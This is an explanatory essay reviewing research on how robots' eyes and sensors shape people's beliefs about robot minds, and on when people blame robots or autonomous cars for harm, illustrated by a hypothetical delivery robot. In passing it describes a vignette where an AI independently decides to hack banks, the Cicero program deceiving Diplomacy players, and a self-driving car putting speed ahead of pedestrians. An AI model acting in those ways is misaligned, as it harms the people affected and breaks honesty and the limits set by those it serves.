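The deeper sockets helped people because they made Pepper's eyes look more limited, but designers usually give robots eyes to make the robots seem more responsive. Tampere University's *Eyes affect our perception of a humanoid robot’s mind* (2025) describes a study by Jari Hietanen, Samuli Linnunsalo and Dennis Küster. The researchers used an image generator to create realistic pictures of humanoid robots, each in one version with eyes and one without.

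In the first experiment in *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind* (Dolan, 2026), 200 people rated robots' *agency*, which covers abilities such as planning and self-control, and their *experience*, or capacity for feelings such as fear. Robots with eyes received higher ratings for both, and the difference was larger for robots with childlike proportions. Robots with a screen for a face scored slightly higher than those with a solid face, perhaps because people associate screens with advanced technology.

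A second experiment measured how quickly another 100 people paired the pictures with words such as "planful" and "mindless", or "sensitive" and "unfeeling". They associated eyes more readily with the words for agency and feeling. Hietanen's team infers that eyes affect people's perception of a mind before they consciously think about it. But people might link eyes with minds in general without deciding that a particular robot can plan. The experiment also used still pictures, and the researchers made the eyeless versions by removing the eyes from a human-like face, which may have made some of those robots look unfinished. People might attribute more of a mind to a robot designed without eyes.

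A robot's behaviour can have a similar influence. In *Mind Perception in HRI*, Cucciniello, Sangiovanni and colleagues (2023) showed people two videos of Pepper giving a man the same test in different styles. An authoritarian Pepper kept its gaze on him and urged him to hurry, while a neutral one always looked distracted. Of 43 viewers asked which was more capable of consciousness, 33 chose the authoritarian version. The two also differed in voice, gestures and eye colour, so gaze may not have been the main reason.

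Beliefs about a robot's senses also accompany beliefs about what it can understand. A robot that can't eat isn't very convincing when it says a cake is delicious. In *Factors influencing subjective opinion attribution to conversational robots*, Sakamoto, Uchida and colleagues (2025) asked 389 people in Japan to rate how well a robot could understand 90 matters of opinion, such as the enjoyment of food, and how far it possessed each of the five senses. Participants watched a seven-second clip of either a very human-like android or a small, mechanical-looking robot, and read either that it ran on AI or that a person operated it remotely.

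For both robots and both descriptions, people who thought the robot had better senses also thought it understood more. The values below are the differences in perceived understanding, in standard deviations, associated with a difference of one standard deviation in perceived senses, with the other factors held constant.

| Robot | Smell, taste and touch | Sight and hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Android, run by AI | 0.31 | 0.22 |
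| Android, operated remotely | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Small robot, run by AI | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Small robot, operated remotely | 0.38 | 0.37 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Sakamoto and colleagues had to transform the ratings in two of the four groups. Everyone within a group watched the same clip, so the differences within each group came from the viewers, not the robot. The study therefore can't show that giving a robot better sensors would make its opinions more believable. Some people may also give robots high ratings for everything. An earlier study that Sakamoto and colleagues cite provides more direct evidence. In that study, people found a robot's comments about food more credible after it had mimed eating. Miming didn't give the robot a sense of taste, so people can evidently credit a robot with a sense, and believe opinions that depend on it, because the robot acts as if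 it has that sense.

### Looking human and being able to see

Besides asking people to rate robots, psychologists study quicker reactions with tests of *visual perspective taking*, which means working out what someone else can see or how it looks to them. *Human-like interactions prompt people to take a robot's perspective* describes a test in which a robot sits across a table from the participant, with a numeral between them that looks like a 6 to the participant and a 9 from the robot's side. More people answered "9" when a video showed the robot looking at the numeral than when it looked elsewhere, which suggests that they had adopted its viewpoint. With still pictures, the robot's gaze made no significant difference.

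In another common test, people count dots on the walls of a virtual room. They tend to do worse when a figure in the room can see a different number of dots, even though its view is irrelevant. Researchers disagree about whether robots have this effect. *People Do not Automatically Take the Level-1 Visual Perspective of Humanoid Robot* (2021) reports that they do not, but *Level-1-visual perspective taking for human and robot avatars* reports an effect with a machine-like robot. Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Good to see you R2-D2*, suggest that the robot in the 2021 study may have had no effect because its head and face were all one colour, so participants could hardly tell where it was looking.

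Berio, in *Try to see it my way*, varied how human a robot looked and whether it could perceive its surroundings. People took its perspective in every case, even when it could not see. The robot need not look human, since in *The influence of robot appearance on visual perspective taking* (2023) a camera was enough for people to do this. People may therefore react to anything that looks like an organ of sight, whether or not it works, rather than to what they believe the robot can see.

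Hu and colleagues think actions matter more than appearance. They used simple shapes that looked nothing like people, some with an eye, some with tentacles and some with both. Participants pressed a left or right key according to the colour of a square. Participants responded five milliseconds faster when the square was on the same side as the correct key from the shape's viewpoint, but only if the shape looked at the square and reached for it. In a later experiment, the effect lasted only if the look came before the reach, as it would if the shape had acted on what it saw.

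Beliefs about whether a robot can see have some influence on how people respond to it. Blech and Liepelt, in *Level 1 Visual Perspective Taking*, told participants that a human or robot figure either could see or was wearing opaque goggles. When participants had to report the figure's view, their own view interfered only if they had been told the figure could see. Beliefs about who controls a robot matter too. In *I See What You Mean*, a robot's face directed people's attention more strongly when they believed a human was controlling it.

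All these experiments used figures on a screen. *More Than Meets The Eye* (2024) suggests that beliefs about a robot's perception may seem unimportant partly because the robot and the participant don't share a space or a task. An experiment with a physical robot gives this view some support. In *Can the robot “see” what I see?*, Morillo-Mendez, Stower and colleagues (2023) placed the small humanoid Nao between two screens. Nao turned its head towards one screen, then a letter appeared on either screen, and participants identified it as fast as they could. They knew that Nao's gaze did not predict where the letter would appear.

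The 46 participants in the analysis were about 18 milliseconds faster when the letter appeared where Nao was looking. This advantage shrank but did not disappear when barriers blocked Nao's view of the screens. Part of the effect therefore depended on whether Nao seemed able to see the screens, and part on the turn of its head alone. Arrows also direct people's attention, so participants could have responded to the head turn without believing that Nao could see.

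A person who knows that a robot can't see may therefore still react slightly as if it could. But these reactions involve thousandths of a second, and no participant had to decide whether to walk in front of the robot. The students in Wang and colleagues' study took several seconds over each judgement and still made many mistakes, which is more worrying for pedestrians.

### What people think happens inside

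A person who knows exactly what a robot's sensors detect still has to guess what it does with the information. In *Hidden Scarecrows*, Mott and Williams found that people make very different guesses after seeing the same behaviour. Their 200 online participants watched short videos in which a person gave a robot an improper command, such as to help cheat at a shared task or tamper with someone's payment details, and the robot responded. The researchers then asked what further information they would need to assess such a robot outside the experiment.

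Many participants assumed the robot had learned from data. They asked what data its makers had used, whether its training covered empathy or sarcasm, and whether it was still learning from the people in the videos. Others assumed a programmer had written its behaviour in advance, and wanted to see its rules, its keywords or the database it chose its words from. A few realised they could not tell from the videos which was true. One asked whether the robot was "simply programmed or an AI", and another whether its responses were scripted or came from a language model.

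Mott and Williams did not count how many people held each view, and their question encouraged participants to speculate. But the answers show that a person's mental model affects which faults they look for. Someone who doesn't realise that a language model writes a robot's replies may not watch for false statements, and someone who doesn't realise that a robot follows a script may get annoyed when it ignores a change of subject. The same could happen with perception. People who think a robot follows a fixed rule to stop for pedestrians may expect it to stop every time, while those who think it learned from examples may wonder how it will respond to someone in a wheelchair or a carnival costume.

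### A robot with eyes and a laser near the floor

A hypothetical delivery robot is 1.2 metres tall and half a metre wide, with two large lenses at the top that look like eyes. The lenses belong to a video-call camera and are not used for steering. The robot navigates with a laser that sweeps a horizontal plane 20 centimetres above the floor, covering the front and both sides. A bystander who uses the lenses to judge what the robot can see could make several mistakes.

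| Situation | What the lenses suggest | What the laser detects |
|---|---|---|
| A woman in its path waves it past | It understands that it can go ahead | Two shins, but no wave |
| A man stands to one side of it | It hasn't noticed him | His legs and their distance |
| The lights go out | It can no longer see | The same outlines as before |
| A table stands across its path, with legs 1.2 metres apart | It sees the tabletop | Two thin legs with room to drive between them |
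| A boy stands behind a suitcase 40 centimetres high | It sees him over the top | Only the suitcase |

The man at the side and anyone in the dark underestimate the robot, but keeping out of its way will probably delay them only a little. The cases with the table and the suitcase are more dangerous because people may overestimate the robot. The boy can look straight into the lenses and conclude that the robot knows he is there.

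Suppose he then steps out 0.8 metres in front of it. The robot is moving at 1.2 metres per second, takes 0.3 seconds to react and slows by 1 metre per second every second. It travels 0.36 metres before it starts to brake and needs another 0.72 metres to stop, so it hits him at about 0.75 metres per second. A robot that had detected him earlier and slowed to 0.6 metres per second would have stopped within 0.36 metres.

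Ordinary experience would do little to correct the boy's mistake. The delivery robot stops for people on an open floor just as it would if its eyes worked, so each stop seems to confirm that they do. He could watch it stop many times without learning that it can't see over a suitcase. Thellman and Ziemke's participants, by contrast, learned about Pepper's sight because it pointed to a basket that a robot with human-like sight would not have chosen.

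## When do people hold a robot responsible for harm?

Two people who see a delivery robot hit a boy as he steps out from behind a suitcase may well disagree about whether the robot was at fault, even though they agree that it struck him. One might take its lenses for working eyes and think it saw him and drove on. The other might know that it steers by a laser near the floor and think it never detected him.

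### Cause, responsibility and blame

Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, separate three meanings of "responsible" with the example of a scientist carrying a glass tube of poison. If a fly gets into her eye and she stumbles and breaks the tube, she is *causally responsible* for the deaths that follow. If she drops it on purpose to kill her colleagues, she is also *morally responsible*, which means other people would be justified in condemning or punishing her. *Role responsibility* is the set of duties that come with a position, such as checking the tubes for cracks. A scientist who neglects that duty can deserve disapproval even if she meant no harm.

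*Blame* is the judgement that an agent is at fault for a harm. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) summarises a "path model" of blame by Malle and others, in which people consider whether the agent caused the harm and whether it did so intentionally. If the harm was unintentional, blame depends on whether the agent had a duty to prevent it and could have done so. Few people would think the delivery robot meant to hurt the boy, so the two witnesses disagree mainly about ability. Whether the robot could have slowed down in time depends on whether it had detected him.

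Experiments don't always separate judgements of cause, moral responsibility and blame. Some average people's answers about all three into a single blame score. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023) asked about cause and responsibility separately, but the two answers about a robot correlated at 0.81. Probably few of the 48 participants thought that the robot caused a failure but was not responsible for it, or the reverse.

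### From perception to blame

In 2019 Yochanan Bigman, Adam Waytz, Ron Alterovitz and Kurt Gray proposed an account of when people will hold robots responsible. People argue about the ethics of drones and self-driving cars but not of tractors or blenders, and Bigman and colleagues think the reason is autonomy. To engineers, autonomy is a robot's ability to work for long periods in a changing environment without outside control. Bigman and colleagues argue that other people judge it by the mental abilities a robot seems to have.

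Bigman and colleagues predict that several beliefs will increase blame. One is *situational awareness*, the belief that the robot knows its action is harmful. People don't hold a young child responsible for a shooting if the child didn't know that guns are dangerous. A robot can't appreciate suffering as a person does, but it may be able to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post, and people may regard that as enough understanding. A second belief is that the robot acts with *intention*. People rarely think that a robot wants anything, but they may think it expects its action to have a certain result. A third is that the robot has *free will*, in the everyday sense that it could have done otherwise. Predictable behaviour makes free will seem less likely, so Bigman and colleagues expect people to see more of it in robots whose workings are hard to understand. Human likeness should strengthen all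 these beliefs, because people assume that something with a face and a voice has a mind.

For an accident, these beliefs form a chain in which each one depends on the one before.

| Step | What a witness would have to believe | What would break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The robot saw the boy | It doesn't steer by its lenses |
| Knowledge | It recognised a person who could get hurt | It registered only an obstacle |
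| Choice | It could have stopped and did not | Its brakes had failed |

A witness who believes all three will probably blame the robot. But Bigman and colleagues point out that people who see suffering look for someone who meant it to happen, so a serious injury might itself convince them that the robot knew what it was doing. Because the link between perceived mental abilities and blame could arise in either direction, an experiment has to change the beliefs first to show that they affect blame.

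### Calling a machine an autonomous robot

*Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2023) tested the effect of changing only what a machine is called. In two *vignette studies*, participants read accounts of accidents and rated the machine's *perceived agency* (its apparent ability to plan, choose and act) and how much they blamed it. The 24 accidents took place in settings that ranged from surgery to cleaning. In one, a machine moving a metal rod along a production line at a car plant drove the rod into a worker's shoulder. Each participant read eight accounts, four about "an autonomous robot" and four about "a machine". Apart from that label, the two versions of each accident were identical.

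| Increase when the machine was an "autonomous robot" (1–7 scales) | First study (145 people) | Second study (143 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agency | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Blame | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Perceived capacity for feeling | not measured | 0.01 |

These differences are small but consistent. In the first study, each additional point of perceived agency was associated with 0.57 points more blame, so the 0.27-point increase in agency would account for about 0.15 points of blame, roughly half the total difference. The same calculation for the second study gives a little under half. Participants thought that both robots and machines had almost no feelings, so perceived feeling can't explain why they blamed the robots more.

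The label changed two things at once, so "robot" and "autonomous" may each have had an effect. Dawtry and Callan compare the effect to a stereotype, since the two labels could refer to the same machine. However, someone who reads "autonomous" may reasonably infer that the machine chose its own movements and that nobody was guiding the rod. Each participant also saw both labels, so some may have guessed what the researchers were testing.

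Participants rated agency and blame in the same questionnaire, after reading about the injury. Dawtry and Callan did not test whether blame had raised perceived agency, because earlier research on how people judge one another suggests that beliefs about mental states affect blame and not the reverse. Their third experiment provides better evidence about the direction of the effect, because the 282 participants read about an armed humanoid robot and rated its agency before learning that it had fired its machine gun during a raid and that a girl had died of her wounds. Half of them read that the robot had advanced sensors that gave it a "detailed and accurate representation of its environment", and the rest read that it had ordinary cameras, microphones and motion sensors.

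Participants rated the more sophisticated robot higher than the simpler one for both agency (4.24 versus 3.15) and blame (3.53 versus 2.95). Blame increased by 0.53 points for each additional point of agency, close to the figures from the first two studies. This match supports the idea that perceived agency leads to blame, though it may be partly luck because the difference in blame is imprecise. Both blame scores were still below the middle of the scale, and participants blamed the humans in charge more than either robot.

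The experiment doesn't show which difference between the robots affected blame, because the sophisticated robot had better sensors, better recognition of people and objects, better navigation and less human oversight all at once. Participants could have blamed it more because they assumed it had seen the girl, or because nobody was supervising it. The account of the raid was too unclear for anyone to know what the robot had detected.

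### Who was in control?

Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan found a larger effect of autonomy in a study of workplace accidents, described in the NC State press release *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?* The 164 participants read scenarios (18, according to Inverse) in which human–robot teams had failed at a task, and divided the blame among the human, the robot and environmental factors. They blamed a non-autonomous robot slightly more than the environment, but blamed an autonomous robot almost as much as the human.

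According to the study's abstract, the human generally received the most blame. The press release reprints the abstract but also states that participants "usually blamed the robot" if it was autonomous, which the abstract doesn't support.

In these scenarios, a person either operated the robot or only monitored it, so describing the robot as autonomous also gave the human less control. Participants may have simply blamed whoever was in charge, which would be reasonable and would not require believing that robots have minds. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) draws the same distinction between perceived mind, a judgement about mental abilities, and perceived autonomy, which also depends on how much freedom the team's structure allows.

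Another set of experiments suggests that blame depends more on who made the harmful choice than on whether that was a person or a machine. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a person and an AI. One told the other to make money, and the other decided independently to hack into banks. Participants saw the hacker as more of a cause of the harm and more to blame for it, whether the hacker was the person or the AI. They also thought the hacker was better able to foresee the harm.

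People consider more than who was in control when they assign responsibility. Kawai and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people gave an autonomous robot more of the blame or credit for a result, even though its autonomous behaviour had not directly contributed to the task. The participants seem to have treated autonomy as a general quality of the robot rather than as a fact about the particular failure.

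### Knowing about a risk

A robot can detect something without understanding that it is dangerous. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, Kneer and Stuart tested whether the difference between detecting and understanding a danger affects blame. They analysed responses from 347 people who had read about Jarvis, an AI-driven robot that manages potato fields for a farming company. Jarvis is aware of a 20% chance that a new fertiliser will pollute the groundwater but uses the fertiliser anyway. The researchers measured *recklessness*, which means knowingly taking a substantial risk of harm, by asking how far participants agreed that Jarvis knew it was putting people's health at risk.

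Each participant read about one of three versions of the robot. The simplest has concepts such as "potato", "dollar" and "yield", but not "pollution" or "human health". The middle version also has those two concepts, can communicate in language and forms hypotheses about what people are thinking, an ability psychologists call *theory of mind*. The most advanced version also has something like emotions. For example, it learns about distress by associating it with a low battery.

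Participants were much less likely to think that the simplest version of Jarvis knew about the risk to health, and they blamed it much less. Differences in the robot's described abilities accounted for about 35% of the variation in judgements of knowledge and 13% of the variation in blame. The other two versions received similar ratings, so the quasi-emotions made no detectable difference. Many local people became seriously ill in half of the stories and nobody did in the rest, but this had no significant overall effect on judgements of knowledge or blame. Participants seem to have blamed Jarvis for taking the risk.

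All three versions had the same estimate of the chance of pollution. Participants evidently thought a robot could have this estimate without knowing that people's health was at stake, which is reasonable if the robot has no concept of health. Similarly, a witness might agree that the delivery robot detected something but deny that it knew anyone was there.

Kneer and Stuart conclude that people begin to blame a robot for recklessness once it has theory of mind. Their experiment can't establish this, because the middle version of the robot, Jarvis, gained the concepts of pollution and human health and the use of language at the same time as theory of mind. Hearing that Jarvis had those two concepts may have been enough for participants to blame it. A fourth version, with the concepts but no understanding of people's thoughts, would have helped settle the question.

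All three robots received similar ratings for how *wrong* it was to use the fertiliser. Kneer and Stuart find this puzzling, because it implies that a robot can do wrong without being to blame. Participants may have taken the question to be about the fertiliser, and agreed that "it was wrong for Jarvis to use" it because they thought nobody should have used it.

### Does the robot have to be conscious of what it detects?

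People sometimes act on things they have seen without being aware of them. *Does conscious perception render agents more responsible?* (Simmons, Krasich and colleagues, 2025) reports three online vignette studies in which participants judged agents who had seen information relevant to how they should act, either consciously or only unconsciously. Participants held the agents at least partly responsible in both cases, but more responsible when the perception was conscious.

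For bad outcomes, this difference depended on whether participants thought the agent should and could have consciously noticed the information. This is a judgement about *foreseeability*, meaning whether the agent could have been expected to see the harm coming. An agent can be responsible for what it failed to notice if it had a duty to notice it and was able to.

Applying this to robots is an extrapolation, but the delivery robot shows how it might work. The video-call camera may well have recorded the boy's face, but the steering software used only the laser and could not use that image. Only the witness who mistakes the lenses for eyes will think the robot could and should have noticed the boy. Both witnesses may also overestimate how predictable the collision was. Stedtler and Leventi (2025) point out in *Who is responsible?* that people tend to do this when they know how an event ended.

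Philosophers disagree about what kind of awareness responsibility requires. *Equal Rights for Zombies?* (Madva, 2019) distinguishes *access consciousness*, in which information is available for an agent to deliberate and act on, from *phenomenal consciousness*, which is what it feels like to see or hear something. Neil Levy holds that only access consciousness matters for moral responsibility, and Madva argues against this. On Levy's view, a robot could meet the awareness requirement without feeling anything, if what it detected could guide its decisions. The results of Simmons and colleagues can't show which view ordinary people hold, because a person who consciously sees something normally both has the feeling and can use the information.

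### Why a capable robot may get less of the blame

The robot's involvement was clear in the experiments on accidents and fertiliser, but the cause was much less obvious to participants in a game designed by Kawai and colleagues. Each participant played ten rounds with a person, ten with a small robot called Sota and ten with a computer. In every round, each player chose to ask for more money or to give way. The table shows how much the participant gained or lost.

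| Participant's choice | Partner asks for more | Partner gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more | −10 yen | +100 yen |
| Give way | +20 yen | 0 yen |

The researchers told participants that earlier players had earned an average of 500 yen. This average was made up, and almost impossible to reach. Every partner asked for more six times and gave way four times, in random order. A participant who always asked for more would have earned 340 yen, and a single wrong guess about the partner's choices would bring the total below 500. All the participants earned less than 500 yen, and then rated how far they and their partner had caused the shortfall and were responsible for it.

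On average, participants blamed themselves more than the robot, rating themselves 4.7 out of 7 as the cause and the robot 3.4. After the game, the more agency they thought the robot had, the less they saw it as the cause (a correlation of −0.40) and the less responsible they held it (−0.43). Those who thought it was more able to feel things like pain or anger held it more responsible (0.34).

Agency had the opposite effect in the accident studies, and Stedtler and Leventi contrast a similar finding with the workplace results. The two results can be reconciled, because people may think an intelligent robot could have avoided an injury it plainly caused, but think someone else is at fault when it isn't clear who made a mistake. Zonca and colleagues suspected something similar in the length-judging experiment, where people seemed to blame themselves for disagreeing with a robot.

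A person working alongside a capable robot may therefore take the blame for the robot's error, while an onlooker who sees that error injure someone blames the robot. The evidence that people working with a robot blame themselves is modest. Participants' ratings of the robot before the game did not predict whom they held responsible. Only their later ratings did, so they may have decided that the loss was their own fault and then rated the robot as clever. They also lost only a few hundred yen, and all were Japanese. Kawai and colleagues note that people in Japan tend to attribute failures to themselves.

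The result for feeling needs similar caution. Kawai and colleagues suggest that people find a robot with emotions uncanny, or see selfish motives in its choices, and don't react this way to a computer. But the correlation for the computer was 0.28, not much lower than the robot's 0.34, so the experiment doesn't show that the two differ. The experiment also doesn't contradict Dawtry and Callan, whose participants attributed too little feeling to any of the machines for feeling to explain differences in blame.

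### Different kinds of AI

Most of these studies ask about one imaginary machine at a time. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 Americans about 14 real AI systems and 12 other things, from a rock to an adult human. Each participant rated 13 of them on scales from 0 to 100. The researchers measured *moral agency*, the capacity to do right or wrong, by averaging ratings of how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome.

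The Roomba robot vacuum scored 23 for moral agency, the lowest of the AI systems. A Tesla with Full Self-Driving scored the highest at 55, about the same as a chimpanzee and far below an adult human's 94. A plate scored 9, so the lowest scores probably mean very little.

The AI systems that seemed better at planning and self-control tended to score higher for moral agency, as did those that seemed more able to feel. The two relationships were about equally strong. But Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy by negotiating with and deceiving other players, scored highest for planning and self-control (39) but relatively low for moral agency.

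The harm each system can do may explain the difference, since a car can kill people, unlike a board-game program. Bigman and colleagues predicted that a robot's capacity for harm would affect judgements of its responsibility. The Tesla's high score is otherwise surprising, because it has no face and participants had read that it drives "with human supervision". However, Ladak and colleagues did not vary the danger separately, and a car differs from a game program in many other ways.

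Human likeness may still raise blame when other things are equal. Kawai and colleagues cite an experiment by Hinds and others in which people blamed a human-like robot for a failed task more than a machine-like one. The humanoid robot Sophia and two chatbots, one for companionship and one for mental health, ranked just below the Tesla for moral agency, although their social roles may have contributed as much as their appearance. There is less evidence on free will. Dawtry and Callan cite research in which people attributed more agency to robots that behaved unpredictably. This fits the prediction about robots that are hard to understand, but the research doesn't show that people also blame unpredictable robots more.

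### The responsibility gap

All this evidence describes whom people blame, not who deserves blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody deserves blame for some harms. He called this the *responsibility gap*, and Robert Sparrow later applied the idea to autonomous weapons. As a machine learns and makes its own decisions, its makers and users can no longer control what it does, so it seems unfair to punish them for its mistakes. If the machine can't be responsible either, there is nobody left to hold responsible.

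Lauwaert and Oimann distinguish a responsibility gap from not knowing who is responsible. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, one crew member had left the doors open, another person had failed to check them, and the designers had also made mistakes. Dividing the responsibility was very hard, but several people clearly bore some of it. In a responsibility gap, investigators could learn every fact about the accident and still find nobody at fault.

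On the traditional view, people are morally responsible for a harm if they helped to cause it, could weigh up their decision, and knew or should have known what might follow. Matthias and Sparrow add that they must have had control over events once these were under way. Lauwaert and Oimann reject this condition with the example of a driver who knows he has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. They hold him responsible because he chose to drive despite knowing the risk, even though he had no control over the car at that moment. They think the same reasoning applies to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and to the owner of a self-driving car. Neither can predict a particular accident, but both know, or ought to know, what kinds of accident can happen.

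This reply seems right about control, but it assigns a lot of responsibility to the user. The manager of a railway station can foresee that a delivery robot might hit someone, but may not know that it can't detect a boy behind a suitcase, especially if the robot has what look like eyes. The company that decided where to put the laser is in a much better position to know. Somebody could have foreseen the danger in this case, so there is no responsibility gap. Lauwaert and Oimann accept that one may remain when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

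*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes further and calls the responsibility gap a "mirage". It argues that an AI system built to optimise some measure can't govern itself by norms and so can't be responsible for harm, which leaves all the responsibility with the people who design, deploy and operate it. But Matthias could accept that the machine bears no responsibility without accepting that those people bear all of it. A storm can't be responsible for the damage it does, but it doesn't follow that some person must be. To hold the people involved responsible, the paper still needs to show that they could have foreseen the harm.

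When an autonomous system causes harm, investigators may find nobody to hold responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses autonomous AI agents that may have no human operator, and suggests developing ways to hold either the AI itself or an associated party, such as its owner, accountable. This could be useful whether or not the AI deserves blame. The problem is probably less common with physical robots, which are harder to run anonymously than software.

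### Does a robot deserve the blame it gets?

People's blame is weak evidence that a robot deserves it, because their judgement can rest on false beliefs. The witness who mistakes the delivery robot's lenses for eyes blames it for ignoring a boy it never detected. And if the "autonomous robot" and the "machine" at the car plant are the same device, it deserves the same amount of blame whatever it is called.

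Lauwaert and Oimann give another reason to doubt that robots can be morally responsible. In their view, holding someone responsible makes them a fitting target for anger or punishment, which makes no sense unless the target can feel the effect in some way. Present machines can't, so calling them morally responsible would be absurd. The capacity to feel is not enough by itself, since nobody holds a dog morally responsible for knocking over a vase with its tail. Participants in Dawtry and Callan's studies apparently did not require this capacity, because they gave the robots some of the blame even though they thought the robots felt practically nothing.

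Philosophers who follow P. F. Strawson explain responsibility through *reactive attitudes*, such as resentment and gratitude, that people have towards one another. On this view, how people actually treat each other is central to what responsibility is, so a widespread habit of resenting robots would be hard to dismiss as a simple error. Stedtler and Leventi object that these attitudes often reflect power and stereotypes instead of moral wrongs. They cite a study in which men liked male robots that refused morally questionable commands but did not like female robots that did the same. If people's reactions can be unfair in this way, the fact that a reaction is common doesn't show that it is deserved.

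The answer might also change as machines change. Lauwaert and Oimann imagine a scientist gradually replacing a person's nerve cells with chips that do exactly the same work. If that person could still feel pain, it would be rash to rule out feeling in every future machine. They do not predict that robots will feel pain, and they add that feeling pain would not be enough to make a robot responsible.

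Blaming a machine might have a point even if the machine doesn't deserve it. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) consider a self-driving car that puts a quick journey ahead of pedestrians' safety. By blaming the car, people can protest against this and show others that they care about pedestrians, even if the car understands none of it. Blame is less suited to retribution, because it can hardly harm a machine that feels nothing. Altehenger and Menges claim only that there is some reason to blame AI systems, which other reasons may outweigh.

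One reason not to blame the machine is that doing so could let its makers escape blame. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, Wasserziehr warns that treating AI systems as human makes it easier for their creators to dodge responsibility. Pedestrians could protest just as well by blaming the company that set a self-driving car's priorities, and a court can make the company pay damages.

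## Are machines blamed more than people for the same accident?

If a porter with a luggage trolley had hit the boy behind the suitcase, people might have blamed the porter less than the delivery robot, or more, even if the speed and the injuries were the same. Most of the experiments on Jarvis and on "autonomous robots" compared one machine with another, so they don't show how blame differs between people and machines. To find out, researchers describe the same accident to different people and change only whether a person or a machine was in control. They have done this most often with car accidents.

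### Six emergencies on the road

For their 2023 paper *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues asked 206 people in the UK to imagine riding in a car during six emergencies. The emergencies were a child running out from between parked cars, a pedestrian crossing the road, bus passengers crossing in front of a stopped bus, a deer jumping into the road, another car pulling out at a junction, and a tree falling. Each had three endings. For example, after swerving to avoid the child, the car either misses everything, hits a parked car without hurting anyone, or hits a parked car and leaves the passenger with minor injuries.

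Half the participants read that an advanced autonomous system was driving, and half that an experienced person was. Both drivers had an impeccable safety record, and the events were identical for both groups. After each of the 18 stories, participants rated how much the driver was to blame and how much they trusted it to drive safely in future.

In five of the six emergencies, participants blamed the autonomous system more than the human driver. The gap was about 0.4 standard deviations, and it appeared only when the car hit something. In the bus story, participants blamed the human driver more, by a similar margin. Across all six emergencies, the extra blame for the autonomous system was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.075). A study of different accidents could therefore have reached a different conclusion.

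Participants trusted the human driver more overall, by about 0.8 standard deviations. In the bus story, they blamed the human driver more for the accident, but the gap in trust only narrowed and they still preferred the human as a driver.

Participants' earlier attitudes help explain this. Those who initially said they trusted automated vehicles also tended to trust the autonomous system after an incident, with correlations of about 0.6. For human drivers, the equivalent correlations were 0.12 to 0.29. People apparently judge a human driver as an individual but see one autonomous car as an example of the technology. Blame had almost no relation to earlier attitudes in either group. This counts against the idea that participants blamed the autonomous system because they already disliked the technology, although their attitudes were measured with only two questions.

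### What the driver could have foreseen

Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues called the result a double standard in *The Blame Game*, their first report of this experiment. But a uniform double standard would add to the machine's blame in every story, so it can't explain the result in the bus story. Zhang and colleagues suggested that people stereotype machines as reacting faster and more accurately, and humans as better at working out what is about to happen.

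A deer appears without warning, so hitting something while avoiding it looks like a poor reaction. But passengers who have just got off a bus often cross the road, so a careful human driver would slow down near a bus at a stop even though it hides them. People may not expect a machine to make that inference, so they blame it less for failing to. On this account, blame depends on how foreseeable the danger was, and people think humans can foresee some dangers that machines can't.

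Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with 200 new participants and four stories, each with one version that had strong warning signs and one that had weak signs. In the first story, a pedestrian either faces the road and looks both ways before stepping out, or faces away from it and steps backwards. In the second, two people at the roadside are either quarrelling or chatting before one steps into the road. In the third, pedestrians emerge from in front of either a bus or a lorry. In the fourth, a child runs out from the opposite side of the road while another child at the kerb is either waving towards the road or reading a book.

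| Situation | More blame for | More trust in |
|---|---|---|
| Five emergencies in the first experiment | Autonomous system | Human driver |
| Bus story in the first experiment | Human driver | Human driver, by less |
| Weak warning signs in the follow-up | Autonomous system | Human driver |
| Strong warning signs in the follow-up | Human driver | Human driver, by less |

The follow-up fits the prediction, but the effect on blame is small. The change in the gap between human and machine accounted for about 2% of the relevant variation in ratings (*p* = 0.032). The gap depended more on whether the car crashed or narrowly avoided a collision, which accounted for 9%. The stereotypes might explain this too, since a near-miss gives people no reason to complain about a machine's reactions, but the same pattern would also appear if people were angrier about harm done by machines.

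Zhang and colleagues did not ask participants how well they thought either driver could react or anticipate danger. They inferred these beliefs from the blame ratings that the beliefs were supposed to explain. They also did not report separate results for the bus and the lorry, which would have been the closest test of the original reversal.

Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Franklin and others that seems to contradict their own. As driving situations became more difficult, blame decreased equally for human and automated drivers. But darkness, heavy traffic or a lack of warning can each make a situation difficult, and people may think machines cope well with some of these problems and badly with others. An overall measure of difficulty could hide those differences.

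### Do people expect more of a machine, or demand more?

People's direct ratings of drivers are a more serious problem for the idea that they blame machines more because they expect superior abilities from them. Mei, Cannon and colleagues (2025), in *Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions*, asked 301 people in the UK to rate human and AI operators out of ten. Human drivers scored 7.6 for capability and AI drivers 6.3. For robustness, which includes coping with unforeseen conditions, the scores were 7.3 and 6.3. If people think AI copes worse in an emergency, it is odd that they blame it more for failing in one.

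Mei and colleagues did not ask about reaction speed, so participants might still have believed that AI reacts faster. "Expect" can also mean either "predict" or "demand", and people could predict that a machine will drive worse than a person while demanding that it drive better.

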